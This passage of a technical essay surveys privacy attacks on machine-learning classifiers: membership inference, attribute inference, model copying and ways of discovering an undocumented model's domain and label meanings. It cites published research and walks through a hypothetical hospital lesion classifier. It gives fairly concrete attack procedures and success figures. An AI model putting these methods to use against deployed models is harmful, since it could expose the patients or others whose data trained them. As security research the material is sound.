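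The usual way to train such a network is with the pinball loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates differently. For a 1% false positive rate, each unit by which the prediction is too high adds 0.01 to the loss, and each unit by which it is too low adds 0.99. The average loss is therefore lowest when 99% of scores fall below the prediction. This loss is hard to minimise in practice, so Thaker and colleagues had the network predict the mean and spread of the scores and calculated the cutoff from those.

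This network only has to learn what makes an image easy for the target to classify, whereas a shadow model has to perform the target's task. Some of what the network learns carries over from one class to another.

Thaker and colleagues also changed the score to the gap between the two largest logits, regardless of which classes they represent. An attacker can compute this gap from output probabilities without label names, because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. With outputs of 0.81 and 0.12, the score is ln(0.81/0.12), or about 1.9. The attacker doesn't need the diagnosis either, and when the target model classifies the image correctly, the new score is the same as the original. The change improved quantile regression on missing classes but made LiRA even worse. Removing label names therefore does little to stop quantile regression, the attack that works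 best for someone with poor data.

Both attacks are weak in absolute terms. Each class had about 1,245 members and 500 non-members, so quantile regression would find about 47 members and wrongly flag 5 non-members. LiRA would find about 17 members. Roughly four in five of the images that quantile regression flagged would be members if half of the attacker's candidates were, but only about 1 in 27 would be if one candidate in 100 were. The researchers also measured the false positive rate on non-members from the missing class. A real attacker would not have these images, so could not set the threshold as precisely.

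Removing more classes from the attacker's data made little difference. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, quantile regression found about 3.8% of members in the missing classes whether the attacker lacked 100 classes or 900, compared with 9.0% when the attacker had all the data. It also did better than shadow models on hospital records and on posts from online discussion groups when some classes were missing.

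However, the attacker in these tests always had the right general kind of data, such as photographs of everyday objects to attack a classifier of everyday objects. Attacking a lesion classifier with only pictures of cars would be a harder test. Quantile regression had its smallest advantage on CINIC-10, another set of everyday pictures. The missing class changed the mix of features more there than on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, which suggests a completely different domain would weaken the attack further.

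An attacker with no useful data can still rank candidates by the target model's score alone. In one CIFAR-100 test with a missing class, this attack had an AUC of 0.690, compared with 0.709 for quantile regression. But at a 1% false positive rate, it found only 2.0% of members, while quantile regression found 4.6%. Similar data seems to matter most to an attacker who wants to identify a few people with confidence.

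### Learning about the training set as a whole

Property inference against a classifier depends more on the domain. An attacker who wanted to know how many of the hospital's images came from Queensland would need lesion images from both clinics to train the shadow models. An attacker who did not know that the model handled lesions would not think to ask that question.

A generative model is much easier to attack because it produces samples that the attacker can count. *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2021) ran a gender classifier on 20,000 random images from a face generator and used the share of male faces as the estimate for the training set. The estimate was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

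The true shares in this test were 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, in equal numbers, so an attacker who always answered 50% would have been off by 12 points on average. By that standard, an error of 2.4 points is very good. The same method was off by 9.7 points when estimating the share of young people, only slightly better than always answering 50%. The age classifier was right only about 80% of the time, which probably explains much of the error.

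Zhou and colleagues report that the attack also works well without any knowledge of the training data, which they tested using ready-made gender classifiers trained on other collections of faces. Hiding the domain would not help here anyway, because anyone can see from a few outputs that the model generates faces. Removing the metadata could only make sense for models whose outputs don't reveal the domain, such as a model that returns a list of seven numbers.

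In a related attack, attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a person's record and tries to fill in a sensitive value. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) ask whether the model helps, since an attacker with enough similar records could often guess the value from correlations in them. Statisticians call this kind of guessing imputation.

They trained a network to predict surgical procedures from 50,000 Texas hospital records, then tried to identify the Hispanic patients in 10,000 of those records using the other fields. They left race out of the data because it is closely correlated with ethnicity. About 28% of the patients were Hispanic. The table shows what share of each attack's 100 most confident guesses was correct.

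| Attack | 5,000 similar records | 500 similar records | 50 similar records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation, without the model | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation with black-box access | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation with white-box access | 64% | 51% | 50% |

Access to the model added almost nothing when the attacker knew 5,000 records, but white-box access doubled the success rate when the attacker knew only 50. The white-box attacker used the known records to find ten neurons whose activity tracked ethnicity, then used those neurons to infer everyone else's ethnicity. In effect, the model had already learned correlations that the attacker had too little data to find. Black-box access helped much less, and without imputation it did no better than random guessing.

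This weakens the case for relying on the attacker's ignorance, at least if the model file leaks. An attacker with little knowledge of the training distribution can learn more about it from the model, then make better guesses about people who were never in the training set. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it limits only what a model reveals about individual training records.

But Jayaraman and Evans's attacker knew what every column meant. If an API accepted ten unnamed numbers, an attacker would first have to work out which one was age and which was ethnicity. Removing the input description may therefore protect models trained on tables better than models trained on images, since anyone can see what a picture shows.

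### Copying a model without knowing what it does

Model extraction means training a copy of a model on its answers to queries. An attacker with only black-box access to the original can then use white-box methods on the copy, although copying the model does not in itself leak training data. The attacker can compute gradients on the copy and search it for reconstructions of training data, and the provider cannot log or limit those queries. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists inferring sensitive data among the uses of extracted models.

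A copied model is less useful to an attacker than a stolen model file. It imitates the target's answers, but its weights come from training on the attacker's queries. Haim and colleagues' attack, which searches for training examples that explain the weights, would at best recover those queries, not the patients' photographs. The stored statistics that DeepInversion uses would also come from the queries. Attacks that only need gradients of the model's answers should transfer better.

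Copying normally works best with data like the target's. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Data-Free Model Extraction* by copying a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. Querying it with CIFAR-100 pictures produced a copy that was 93.5% accurate. The copy reached at most 66.6% with SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and 37.2% with handwritten digits. A classifier of house numbers was much easier to copy. The original was 96.2% accurate, and even random noise queries produced a copy that was over 84% accurate.

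To do without similar data, Truong and colleagues trained a generator to invent the queries. For each generated image x, they measured how far apart the target and the copy were:

L(x) = Σ<sub>i</sub> |v<sub>i</sub>(x) − s<sub>i</sub>(x)|

Here v<sub>i</sub> and s<sub>i</sub> are the logits that the target and the copy give to class i. The attacker trains the copy to minimize L and the generator to maximize it. The generator therefore keeps producing images, not necessarily recognizable ones, on which the two models' logits differ, and the copy learns from the target's outputs on those images.

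Training the generator requires the gradient of L, which depends on the target's hidden weights. The attacker estimates this gradient by nudging the image in a random direction, querying the target again, and measuring how much L changes. One random direction per image was enough. Although the estimates were very inaccurate, the generator improved as long as they pointed in a direction that increased L.

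After 2 million queries, the copy of the house-number model was 95.2% accurate, almost as good as the original. The copy of the CIFAR-10 model reached 88.1%, or 92% of the original's accuracy, after 20 million queries, which would take 23 days at ten queries a second. These query counts exclude the queries an attacker would need to find good training settings.

Rosenthal, Liang and colleagues (2024) reduced the number of queries needed with *CaBaGE*, which uses eight generators and reuses the most difficult past queries. It matched the best earlier copy of a CIFAR-100 classifier with 2.4 million queries instead of 10 million. It can also work when the service returns only the predicted class and the attacker does not know how many classes there are, because the attacker adds an output to the copy whenever the target returns a new class. This attacker knows only the input format and that the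 model classifies images, which is close to what someone facing an unnamed API would know.

The results were much worse with fewer queries. With 250,000 queries that returned only the winning class, copies of CIFAR-10 models were 26% to 33% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing, but copies of house-number models reached 76% to 84% with 100,000 queries. Rosenthal and colleagues note that an attacker without real data has no easy way to choose training settings, and that they tested only image models with balanced classes. Most pictures in HAM10000 show moles, and this imbalance could make a rare diagnosis harder to find with synthetic queries.

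An attacker who copied the hospital's model would still not know that it diagnoses lesions, but could then privately send the copy any number of pictures to find out.

### What label names are worth to an attacker

Copying a model becomes much easier if the provider publishes its label names. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker who collects no data and asks an image generator for pictures of each class by name. For CIFAR-10, the attacker asks for one realistic picture of the named animal or vehicle against a plain background.

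The attacker sends these pictures to the target and discards any that the target puts in a different class. The remaining pictures tend to be too typical, so the attacker adds increasing amounts of noise to some of them until the target's answer changes, and keeps the versions from just before the change. The attacker then removes pictures whose confidence vectors are outliers and trains a copy on the rest. For text models, a language model writes the examples.

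Ye and colleagues compared this with copying the model using either its real training data or random noise. The noise attack does not use the label names, so its results give some idea of what the attacker loses without them.

| Target model | Accuracy of the target | Copy from real training data | Copy from class names | Copy from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2% | 99.0% | 98.1% | 60.7% |
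| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 88.7% | 85.3% | 82.6% | 38.3% |
| Skin cancer, two classes | 92.3% | 90.7% | 90.1% | 82.3% |
| News topics (BBC) | 95.5% | 90.4% | 87.2% | 74.8% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 86.7% | 85.5% | 80.6% | 62.4% |

Knowing the class names added 44 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Having the real training data as well would have added less than 3 more. So an attacker who knows the names and has a good generator hardly needs the private data to copy the model.

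The generators may have been trained on these public datasets, which would make the attack look better than it is. Ye and colleagues checked this by making a new dataset of cats, dogs and birds from videos, and their copied model reached 86.1% accuracy. This rules out the generators simply reproducing the test pictures, but any image generator has been trained on many other pictures of cats. The attack might do worse on a subject that rarely appears online.

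Knowing the label names improved the copy of the skin cancer model by only about 8 points. That model just classified small pictures as melanoma or not, and noise was enough to copy most of its behaviour. The hospital's seven-class model would probably be harder to copy from noise, so knowing its label names may help more.

Ye and colleagues also used the copies as shadow models for membership inference. At a 1% false positive rate, an attacker with class names found 4.9% of the skin-cancer model's members, and one using noise found 2.9%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 3.2% and 0.8%, so the attacker without names did no better than guessing. But even with class names, the AUCs were only 0.56 for skin cancer and 0.54 for CIFAR-10, so the attacker could infer little about most records. These tests used a single shadow model. With 256 on CIFAR-10, the share of members found rose from 3.2% to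 24.7%.

Class names made more difference to reconstruction. Ye and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct pictures from the target's confidence vectors. With class names, the target classified 78.1% of the reconstructed skin pictures correctly, compared with 51.2% with noise. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 60.8% and 28.5%. As with other inversion attacks, a picture that the target classifies correctly may not look much like the original.

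These comparisons probably overstate what a provider gains by removing the names, because random noise is a crude substitute. Truong and colleagues also had no names, and their copy reached 92% of a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy. They needed 20 million queries, whereas Ye and colleagues started from a few hundred generated pictures per class and added noisy variants. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attackers can copy a model without the names if they make far more queries.

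Label names also matter when an attacker tries to work out how a model was built, for instance to choose a similar design for a copy. An earlier method, KENNEN, trains many models with different designs on the target's own dataset and learns to recognise each design from its outputs. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) found that its accuracy fell from about 80% to about 40%, close to guessing, when the target was trained on photographs or sketches and the attacker's models on cartoons. Their alternative, *DREAM*, trains models on several styles of picture and looks for patterns common to all of them. They call it "domain-agnostic", but by "domain" they mean the style of the pictures, so the attacker still needs the label names to collect pictures of the right things.

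An attacker who knows the domain can copy a model without most of the class names. Ye and colleagues' attacker uses the names to request pictures and to check the target's answers, but someone who knows only that a model diagnoses skin lesions could generate lesions of every kind and use the target's answers as the labels. The copy would work equally well with its sixth output called "class 6". The names therefore help an attacker copy a model mainly by revealing the domain, and removing them achieves little if the attacker can discover the domain some other way.

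## Can an attacker find the domain by querying the unnamed model?

In domain inference, an attacker who doesn't know what a model is for sends it many kinds of pictures and uses its responses to infer which kind it was trained on. A lesion classifier, for example, should give higher confidence scores for photographs of skin than for photographs of lorries.

A classifier always gives an answer, even when the input makes no sense, which makes it hard to infer the domain from its answers. Zhang, Fang and Chang (2024), in *Finding Input Data Domains of Image Classification Models with Hard-Label Black-Box Access*, give the example of a model trained on human faces to detect glasses. It could give the same answers for pictures of cats, so an attacker could not tell from the answers alone that it had learned from people. Zhang et al. describe the problem as ill-posed because many domains could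 fit the same responses. The attacker therefore has to make an assumption about what a plausible domain looks like, usually that it resembles data the attacker can get.

### Ranking whole datasets with a generator

Gu and Chen published the first attack of this kind in 2022. They called it model domain inference (MDI) and later renamed it GDI. The attack ranks a few candidate datasets by how closely they seem to match the hidden domain.

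The attacker trains a GAN on one candidate dataset until its pictures are reasonable imitations, and saves a copy. The attacker then continues training the copy, but now lets the target model's answers influence it. The generator is trained to minimise:

L = −D(G(z)) − λ · log T(G(z))

D is the discriminator's score for realism, and T is the highest probability in the target's confidence vector, whichever class it belongs to. Gu and Chen set λ to 500, so the target's answers strongly affect the loss. A picture with a top probability of 0.9 adds about 53 to the loss, and one with 0.3 adds about 602.

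The extra training distorts the generator's pictures if the candidate dataset is very different from the hidden domain, but changes them little if the two are similar, because the target already classifies those pictures with high confidence. For each candidate, the attacker compares pictures made before and after the extra training, then ranks the datasets from least changed to most changed. Comparing the distorted pictures with the original dataset instead gave worse rankings, because some datasets are harder for a GAN to imitate and their pictures look wrong even before the extra training.

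To measure the change, Gu and Chen used the optimal transport dataset distance (OTDD), which is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one dataset into another. For example, the shortest way to turn a dataset containing 0 and 10 into one containing 1 and 12 is to move 0 to 1 and 10 to 12, an average distance of 1.5. For labelled images, the distance depends on how different the two images are and how different their classes are. Identical datasets have an OTDD of zero. There is no fixed maximum, so an OTDD of 150 means little except in comparison with other OTDDs.

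Gu and Chen tested GDI on eight public datasets: two of handwriting (MNIST and EMNIST), two of clothing (Fashion-MNIST and Clothing), two of faces (LFW and Emotion), and two of animals and objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They reduced each to seven classes and converted the images to greyscale at 36 by 36 pixels. In each test, they trained the target model on one dataset and used the other seven as candidates.

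They scored the rankings with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from search engine research. A perfect ranking scores 1, and mistakes near the top lower the score most. They took the correct ranking from the OTDD between the real datasets. A ranking can score highly even when its first choice is wrong. If three candidates were at distances of 100, 120 and 200 from the target's data, an attack that put the second one first would score (200 − 120)/(200 − 100), or 0.8, for its top choice.

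GDI scored higher than a simpler method on all eight datasets. In the simpler method, the attacker runs model inversion with each candidate dataset as auxiliary data and checks how much the reconstructions differ from that candidate. GDI did worse on the two CIFAR datasets than on handwriting. Gu and Chen think this is because their GANs generated poor images of animals and objects, which made it hard to separate the target's influence from the generator's failures.

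The rankings helped with model inversion. Gu and Chen made 700 reconstructions of each target's training data, 100 per class, with and without the datasets that GDI ranked highest. The best-ranked dataset helped most, and good auxiliary data raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points.

But the choice of datasets made the attacker's job easier. The datasets come in pairs, so every target had a similar dataset among its seven candidates, such as EMNIST for MNIST. The results show that GDI is good at identifying that similar dataset. They are weaker evidence of how well an attacker would do against a lesion classifier with seven candidate datasets unrelated to medicine.

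### Searching for individual classes

A private dataset may resemble only a few classes in the datasets the attacker can find. Gu and Chen reported in 2023 that GDI does poorly in that situation, and introduced a second attack, ADI, which searches for classes instead of whole datasets.

The attacker first arranges the dataset pool as a tree. In the 2023 experiments, the tree had a root, a node for each dataset, and a leaf for each class in a dataset. Every node has a probability, and at the start nodes under the same parent are equally likely. To choose a probe, the attacker takes a random walk down the tree, picking a dataset and then a class according to these probabilities, and selects a picture from that class. With seven datasets, each class in a nine-class dataset initially has a 1 in 63 chance of being picked.

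The attacker sends the picture to the target and calculates the normalised entropy of the confidence vector, which measures how undecided the model is:

H = −(1 / log<sub>2</sub> m) Σ<sub>i</sub> v<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> v<sub>i</sub>

Here m is the number of classes and v<sub>i</sub> is the probability of class i. H is 0 when one class gets all the probability and 1 when every class gets an equal share. Dividing by log<sub>2</sub> m lets the attacker use one threshold for models with different numbers of classes. Gu and Chen count a picture as recognised if H is 0.83 or less.

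This threshold is generous. Suppose a model has ten classes and gives one of them a probability of 0.50, with the rest spread evenly over the other nine. H is 0.78, so the picture counts as recognised. If the top probability is 0.40, H is 0.86 and the picture does not count as recognised. The cutoff is a top probability of about 0.44. The hospital's answer from the first example, with 0.81 for melanoma and 0.12 for mole, has an H of only 0.35.

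When the target recognises a picture, the attacker raises the probability of the picture's class and lowers the other classes in that dataset by the same total. The attacker then does the same for the dataset. A node at level j gains j/|C|, where |C| is the number of nodes in the tree and the root is level 1. When the target doesn't recognise the picture, the changes have the opposite sign.

The 2023 tree had 68 nodes: the root, seven datasets and 60 classes. A recognised class therefore gains 3/68, or about 0.044. If it is one of nine, its probability rises from 0.111 to 0.155, and each of the other eight loses about 0.0055. Its dataset gains 2/68, going from 0.143 to 0.172. After a single picture, the chance of drawing that class on the next walk rises from 1.6% to 2.7%. These steps are so large that three failures in a row would take a class starting at 0.111 below zero. The published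 update rules don't include a minimum, so anyone using them would have to add one.

Gu and Chen also tried steps ten times larger, which made the search swing back and forth without settling, and steps ten times smaller, which made it very slow.

A branch that does well early gets more probes, which gives it more chances to gain probability. To keep the search from getting stuck there, Gu and Chen added a rebalancing step. Whenever a node's probability exceeds its siblings' combined probability, the attacker divides the excess equally among the siblings. For example, if a node is at 0.6 and its siblings total 0.4, the excess is 0.2, so the node falls to 0.4 and its siblings rise to a total of 0.6. Without rebalancing, the results were unstable and often worse.

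The attacker works in rounds of 1,000 pictures and stops when the average H for a round is 0.83 or less. If this hasn't happened after about 100 rounds, the pool probably contains nothing like the target's domain. Otherwise, the attacker draws pictures according to the final probabilities and uses them as auxiliary data.

### How well ADI worked, and at what cost

Gu and Chen took ten classes from each of seven datasets, the same datasets as before without Emotion. They trained five target models, each on ten classes picked at random from the 70, and left the other 60 in the attacker's pool. One target, for instance, learned four handwritten digits, three LFW classes, two kinds of clothing and one CIFAR-100 class. The targets were 91% to 95% accurate.

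ADI met its stopping rule after about 40 rounds for all five targets. Over those rounds, the distance between the pictures it selected and the target's real training data fell. The stopping rule does not use that distance, so the drop is good evidence that the search was moving in the right direction. ADI's final selections were also closer to the real data than the datasets GDI chose.

Model inversion also improved more with ADI's pictures as auxiliary data than with GDI's. Gu and Chen put the advantage at 20%, which is probably a relative figure because the results chart is marked only from 20% to 40%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

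At 1,000 queries a round, ADI takes 40,000 to 50,000 queries. GDI's total is less clear. Gu and Chen count one query for every candidate image in every epoch, or pass through the data. Their figures of about 240,000 images and 50 to 100 epochs give 12 to 24 million queries, or 240 to 600 times ADI's total. But their chart of query counts is marked only up to 8 million, which would be about 33 epochs, and they say ADI needs 100 times fewer queries.

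The 2022 experiments may have used far fewer queries than any of these figures. Gu and Chen trained those generators on 100 images per class, so seven candidates with seven classes each would come to 4,900 images. If the second stage of training used the same images for 50 to 100 epochs, it would take 245,000 to 490,000 queries, or roughly 5 to 12 times as many as ADI. But all of these counts assume only one query each time an image is used. An attacker with black-box access would need extra queries to estimate the gradients for training the generator, as Truong and colleagues did when copying models. ADI clearly needs fewer queries, but how many fewer depends heavily on how the attacker runs GDI.

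The 2025 version of the work, by Gu and colleagues, adds a third attack, LDI, a simple method based on hypothesis testing that they designed for comparison with ADI. In a hypothesis test, one assumes there is no effect and calculates how unlikely the data would be under that assumption. For domain inference, the natural assumption is that a class is unrelated to the target's domain. Suppose a model recognises 10% of unrelated pictures. It would recognise ten or more out of 50 only about 2.5% of the time, so a class that did this well would be a plausible match. An attacker testing 60 unrelated classes would still expect one or two to pass by chance, and would need a stricter cutoff to rule them out.

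Testing 50 pictures from each of 60 classes would take only 3,000 queries, far fewer than ADI used in 2023. Yet Gu and colleagues report that ADI converged fastest and needed the fewest queries of all the methods they compared. LDI may need more than 50 pictures per class, or the pool may have been larger. An adaptive search should save the most queries when the pool is large, because the attacker soon stops using queries on branches that fail.

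### Why a real model might be harder

The pool in the 2023 tests included images closely related to the target's training data, which a real attacker would seldom have. If a target learned three of the ten MNIST digits, the other seven stayed in the pool. They came from the same source and had the same white strokes on a black background, so ADI may have found them partly because they looked like MNIST rather than because they were digits. A public dataset would not normally contain other classes from the same source as a hospital's private photographs.

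The targets were also unusually broad. Each drew on at least five of the seven datasets, so an attacker who chose a dataset at random would usually pick a relevant one. GDI had to choose a single dataset, which could match only part of the target's training data, while ADI could combine classes from several. The comparison shows that ADI solves the problem it was designed for, but few real models sort digits, faces and clothes at the same time. Gu and Chen compared inversion with ADI's data, with GDI's data and with none, but they left out a useful baseline, which is inversion with pictures drawn at random from the pool.

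The inversion results are also weak evidence because Gu and Chen judged the reconstructions by how the target model classified them. They used Fredrikson's original attack, starting from the average of the selected pictures. Wen and colleagues found with the same attack that a classifier can be very confident about an image that looks like static. A higher score therefore means that the auxiliary data made it easier to produce images the target model scores highly, but those images may not look more like the training data.

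Overconfidence could cause a more basic problem by ending the search before it yields any information about the domain. In Gu and Chen's chart, the average H stays between about 0.8 and 1 throughout the search. An H of 0.9 corresponds to a top probability of around 0.35 with the rest spread evenly, so these models had low confidence in most of their predictions. Neural networks often give much higher top probabilities to unfamiliar images. If a ten-class model gave a top probability of 0.9 to pictures of cars, H would be about 0.24, and ADI would count the cars as recognised. The average would then probably be below 0.83 in the first round, and the search would stop there.

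The attacker could lower the threshold. Gu and Chen tried five values from 0.77 to 0.89 and found that 0.83 gave the best inversion results, but they chose it on the same five targets they used to test the attack. A different model might need a very different value. The attacker could try several values and keep the one with the best inversion score, since that score comes from the target's own outputs, but each attempt would take more queries.

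Small greyscale pictures also lack the colour and fine texture that might help an attacker identify a domain. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because the images carry less information but can also differ in fewer ways.

### Searching ImageNet using only the winning class

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), a separate group at the National University of Singapore, addressed several of these problems in *Finding Meaningful Distributions of ML Black-boxes under Forensic Investigation*. They consider an investigator who has seized a device containing an unknown model and wants to know what it does. The investigator is in the same position as an attacker facing an unnamed API, but sees only the top class, not the confidence vector. The group did not repeat GDI or ADI, so its results support the general idea but do not confirm Gu and Chen's figures.

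The method uses ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are arranged in a tree of concepts, so that "airliner" and "warplane" are both kinds of aircraft. For each output of the target model, the investigator measures the share of pictures in each ImageNet class that produce that output. The pictures include rotated, shifted and slightly noisy copies, because a model should give consistent answers for objects it has learned and is less likely to for others.

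Zhang and colleagues tried this on a model trained on CIFAR-10. The best matches for its "airplane" output were airliners, with 94% of their pictures given that label, followed by wings (92%), warplanes (84%) and hammerhead sharks (74%). For "truck", the best match was entertainment centres (96%), ahead of forklifts (90%). They suggest that the rectangular shape of entertainment centres caused the error. A search that relied only on the model's answers would have misidentified the "truck" class as entertainment centres.

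The tree helps remove matches like the shark. The investigator groups the high-scoring classes by how close together they are in the tree and keeps the group with the best score. Airliners, wings and warplanes are close to one another and sharks are far away, so the sharks are dropped. The method did not correct the truck output, which it still labelled "entertainment center" in a later comparison.

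Zhang and colleagues evaluated the selected pictures by using them to copy the target model, then measuring the copy's accuracy on real CIFAR-10 pictures. This is a better test than using the target to score reconstructions. A copy made from 5,000 ImageNet pictures chosen by the search was 72.0% accurate, compared with 63.0% without the tree and 35.5% with 5,000 random ImageNet pictures. The target itself was 94.9% accurate. The copy made from random pictures provides a baseline that the ADI experiments lacked, and its lower accuracy shows that the search found something useful.

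The search for the domain scored each ImageNet class on about 50 pictures, which took roughly 50,000 queries, plus any for altered copies of the pictures. Rosenthal and colleagues' label-only copies of CIFAR-10 models, trained on invented pictures, reached at most 33% accuracy after 250,000 queries. The targets differed, so the comparison is rough, but searching for the domain first seems to have been a good use of queries.

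ImageNet and CIFAR-10 come from different sources, which avoids the problem of sister classes. But they cover many of the same animals and vehicles, so the pool still contained the answer.

Zhang and colleagues then picked two undocumented models at random from Hugging Face. The first had 1,000 outputs, and the search matched 991 of them to single ImageNet classes. Used as an ImageNet classifier, the model correctly labeled about 69.5% of the test pictures and 99.5% of the training pictures. The test accuracy shows that the model's domain is ImageNet. The higher accuracy on the training pictures is strong evidence that the model was trained on them, so in this case finding the domain led directly to a form of membership inference.

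The second model had three outputs, and the search matched all of them to plants. ImageNet's plant category contained only two kinds of flower, so the researchers tried two specialised datasets. Pictures of flowers got a low average score of 0.36, while pictures of leaves got 0.83, and the best-scoring species belonged to the bean family. The researchers guessed that the model classified leaves similar to bean leaves. The file name included "beans", but they did not give this to the algorithm. They later found a second copy of the model with a sample input.

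The attack on the bean model is probably closer to what a real attacker would do than any of the automated tests. The first search only narrowed the domain to plants. A person then looked at the pictures, thought of leaves, and found a dataset to test the idea. An attacker who learned only that the hospital's model responded to skin could do the same, and would soon come across HAM10000.

### Generating probes from descriptions

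Any image collection an attacker uses will have gaps. ImageNet, for example, contains no X-rays. *Domain Bridge* (Zhang, Fang and Chang, 2024) generates the probes rather than collecting them, using Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions.

The attacker starts with a broad description, such as "bird", and generates a batch of pictures from it. The unnamed model classifies them, and the attacker keeps those that produce the output of interest. Image-captioning software describes these pictures, and a language model shortens and merges the captions into new descriptions, such as "green parrot". The attacker uses these to generate the next batch and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

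The final description is chosen for how consistently the target puts the resulting pictures in the same class and for being general enough to produce varied pictures. Without the second requirement, the search might settle on "green parrot on a branch" for a class that includes every parrot. As with ImageNet, the investigator needs to see only the top class for each picture.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Their generated probes led to the right description for 360 classes, compared with 159 for the ImageNet search. For an aeroplane cabin, the ImageNet search returned "cinema" and the new method returned "row of seats in an airplane". The researchers judged the matches by hand and may have been generous, but the difference is too large for that to explain. ImageNet consists mostly of images of objects, so it was poorly suited to probing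 a model of places.

They also repeated the copying test on the CIFAR-10 model. The table combines the results from both papers. Each copy used 5,000 pictures labelled by the target.

| Pictures used to copy the model | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Generated from the descriptions found by *Domain Bridge* | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10 pictures that the target had not trained on | 81.3% |
| ImageNet pictures chosen by the search | 72.0% |
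| Caltech 101, a general set of object pictures | 45.5% |
| Random ImageNet pictures | 35.5% |
| Oxford Flowers | 34.4% |

*Domain Bridge* reports 35.5% for the ImageNet search. This seems to be a mistake, because the figures for all ten classes exactly match the 2023 paper's figures for random pictures. The new method still does better, but by about 13 points instead of 49.

The copy made from generated pictures did slightly better than the one made from real CIFAR-10 pictures. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 generated pictures, using the labels from their search instead of querying the target for labels. This model was 95.2% accurate, about the same as the target. For common subjects such as cats and lorries, an attacker who has worked out the domain hardly needs the target to build an equivalent classifier.

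The most relevant test for the hospital used a Hugging Face model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The search described both of the model's outputs as black and white chest X-rays showing ribs, which revealed the domain but not which output meant pneumonia. Knowing the domain would be enough for an attacker looking for matching auxiliary data. However, this was only one model, and chest X-rays are among the most widely published medical images. Stable Diffusion may be much worse at generating images of a rare type of scan.

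Generating probes takes more computation than searching ImageNet for them. Zhang and colleagues report that on an Nvidia A100, the ImageNet search took 39 seconds and the generative search took 150 minutes. Using the ImageNet search to find a starting point for the generative one cut the total to 50 minutes. That is short enough that an attacker with a stolen model file has little reason not to try it.

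Descriptions also let an attacker search for domains other than pictures. *Label Forensics* (2025) describes the same problem for text classifiers that return only a label. The investigator can send the classifier any sentence, and has a language model to write sentences, a hierarchy of words from the dictionary database WordNet, and a collection of harmful sentences. The harmful sentences are included because a language model may not readily write the kind of text that a content filter was trained to catch. Tables of numbers would be harder to search this way, since an attacker who doesn't know what the columns mean cannot easily write a realistic row.

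### When the search finds nothing, or the wrong thing

All of these methods require the attacker to have, or be able to generate, something similar to the hidden domain. When ImageNet contains nothing similar, Zhang and colleagues' search returns "not found", and Gu and Chen expect ADI not to converge. An attacker can learn from such a failure and try a different pool. A false match is a bigger problem because it looks like success. In one test, the search matched the model's grey whale class to dugongs with a score of 0.94 and to tiger sharks with 0.90. Those matches would still be useful to an attacker, but an entertainment centre in place of a truck would not.

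The hospital's model might produce many false matches. Most of its training pictures show moles, so it could easily classify any unfamiliar picture as "mole". Every class in the pool would then appear to match that output. The attacker would have to look at the other six outputs, where a consistent response would be stronger evidence of a match.

A provider could also cause false matches deliberately. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the 60,000 MNIST digits plus 500 CIFAR-10 pictures per class, with aeroplanes, for example, labelled "0". The model was still 99.2% accurate. Their own search returned wings, airliners, warplanes and airships for the digit 0, with a score of 0.745, so an attacker would have concluded that the model recognised aircraft.

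This was a single test on very simple images, against an attacker who did not expect a trick. ImageNet also has no handwritten digits, so the search could not have found the right answer even without the decoys. If the pool had included digits, the search would probably have found two strong matches for each output, and the attacker would have had to decide which was real.

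## Can the meaning of unlabelled outputs be recovered?

An attacker who learns that the hospital's model classifies skin lesions still doesn't know which output means melanoma. Often this doesn't matter, because knowing the domain is enough to collect auxiliary data or copy the model. But to run a membership test based on the loss, the attacker has to know which output corresponds to the correct diagnosis. An attacker who reconstructs an image of "class 6" would also want to know which type of lesion it represents, and one who hoped to sell a stolen copy of the model would need all seven labels.

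If labelled examples are public, the attacker can use them to find out what each output means. For the hospital's model, the attacker could download HAM10000, send perhaps 20 photographs of each of the seven diagnoses, and note which output scored highest most often for each. If the model is fairly accurate, these 140 queries would probably identify most of the outputs. A few labelled X-rays would likewise show which output of the Hugging Face pneumonia detector means pneumonia.

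The problem is harder when nobody has published labelled examples, or when the attacker hasn't found the domain yet. The main evidence comes from model search, where people look for useful models in large, badly documented collections, and from auditing, where investigators try to work out what an unexplained model does. Neither field studies attacks, and neither usually deals with a provider who is trying to hide what a model does.

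### Naming an output by the pictures that trigger it

Zhang and colleagues (2023) anticipated this work by searching ImageNet to investigate a model one output at a time. In one test, they trained a classifier on ten kinds of animal from ImageNet. The best-matching ImageNet class was exactly right for six of the ten outputs, including the kit fox and the ibex. Three others were near misses, such as a tabby for an Egyptian cat, and the search matched the grey whale output to dugongs. The search pictures came from the same dataset as the training pictures, which made the task easier.

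The search also showed that the Hugging Face model with 1,000 outputs listed them in ImageNet's usual order, so anyone who recognised the dataset could read off every label at once. A provider can block this shortcut by shuffling the outputs without reducing accuracy.

This method can only name an output after a class of pictures the investigator already has. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, got around this with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures that can score how well any phrase fits any picture. They send a set of unlabelled pictures through a network and find the 100 that excite a given output most. They then give each candidate word a score:

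score = log p(word | top pictures) − log p(word)

The first term is high when the word fits the top pictures according to CLIP. The second lowers the score of words that also fit the top pictures of many other outputs, such as "animal" in a model that mostly recognises animals.

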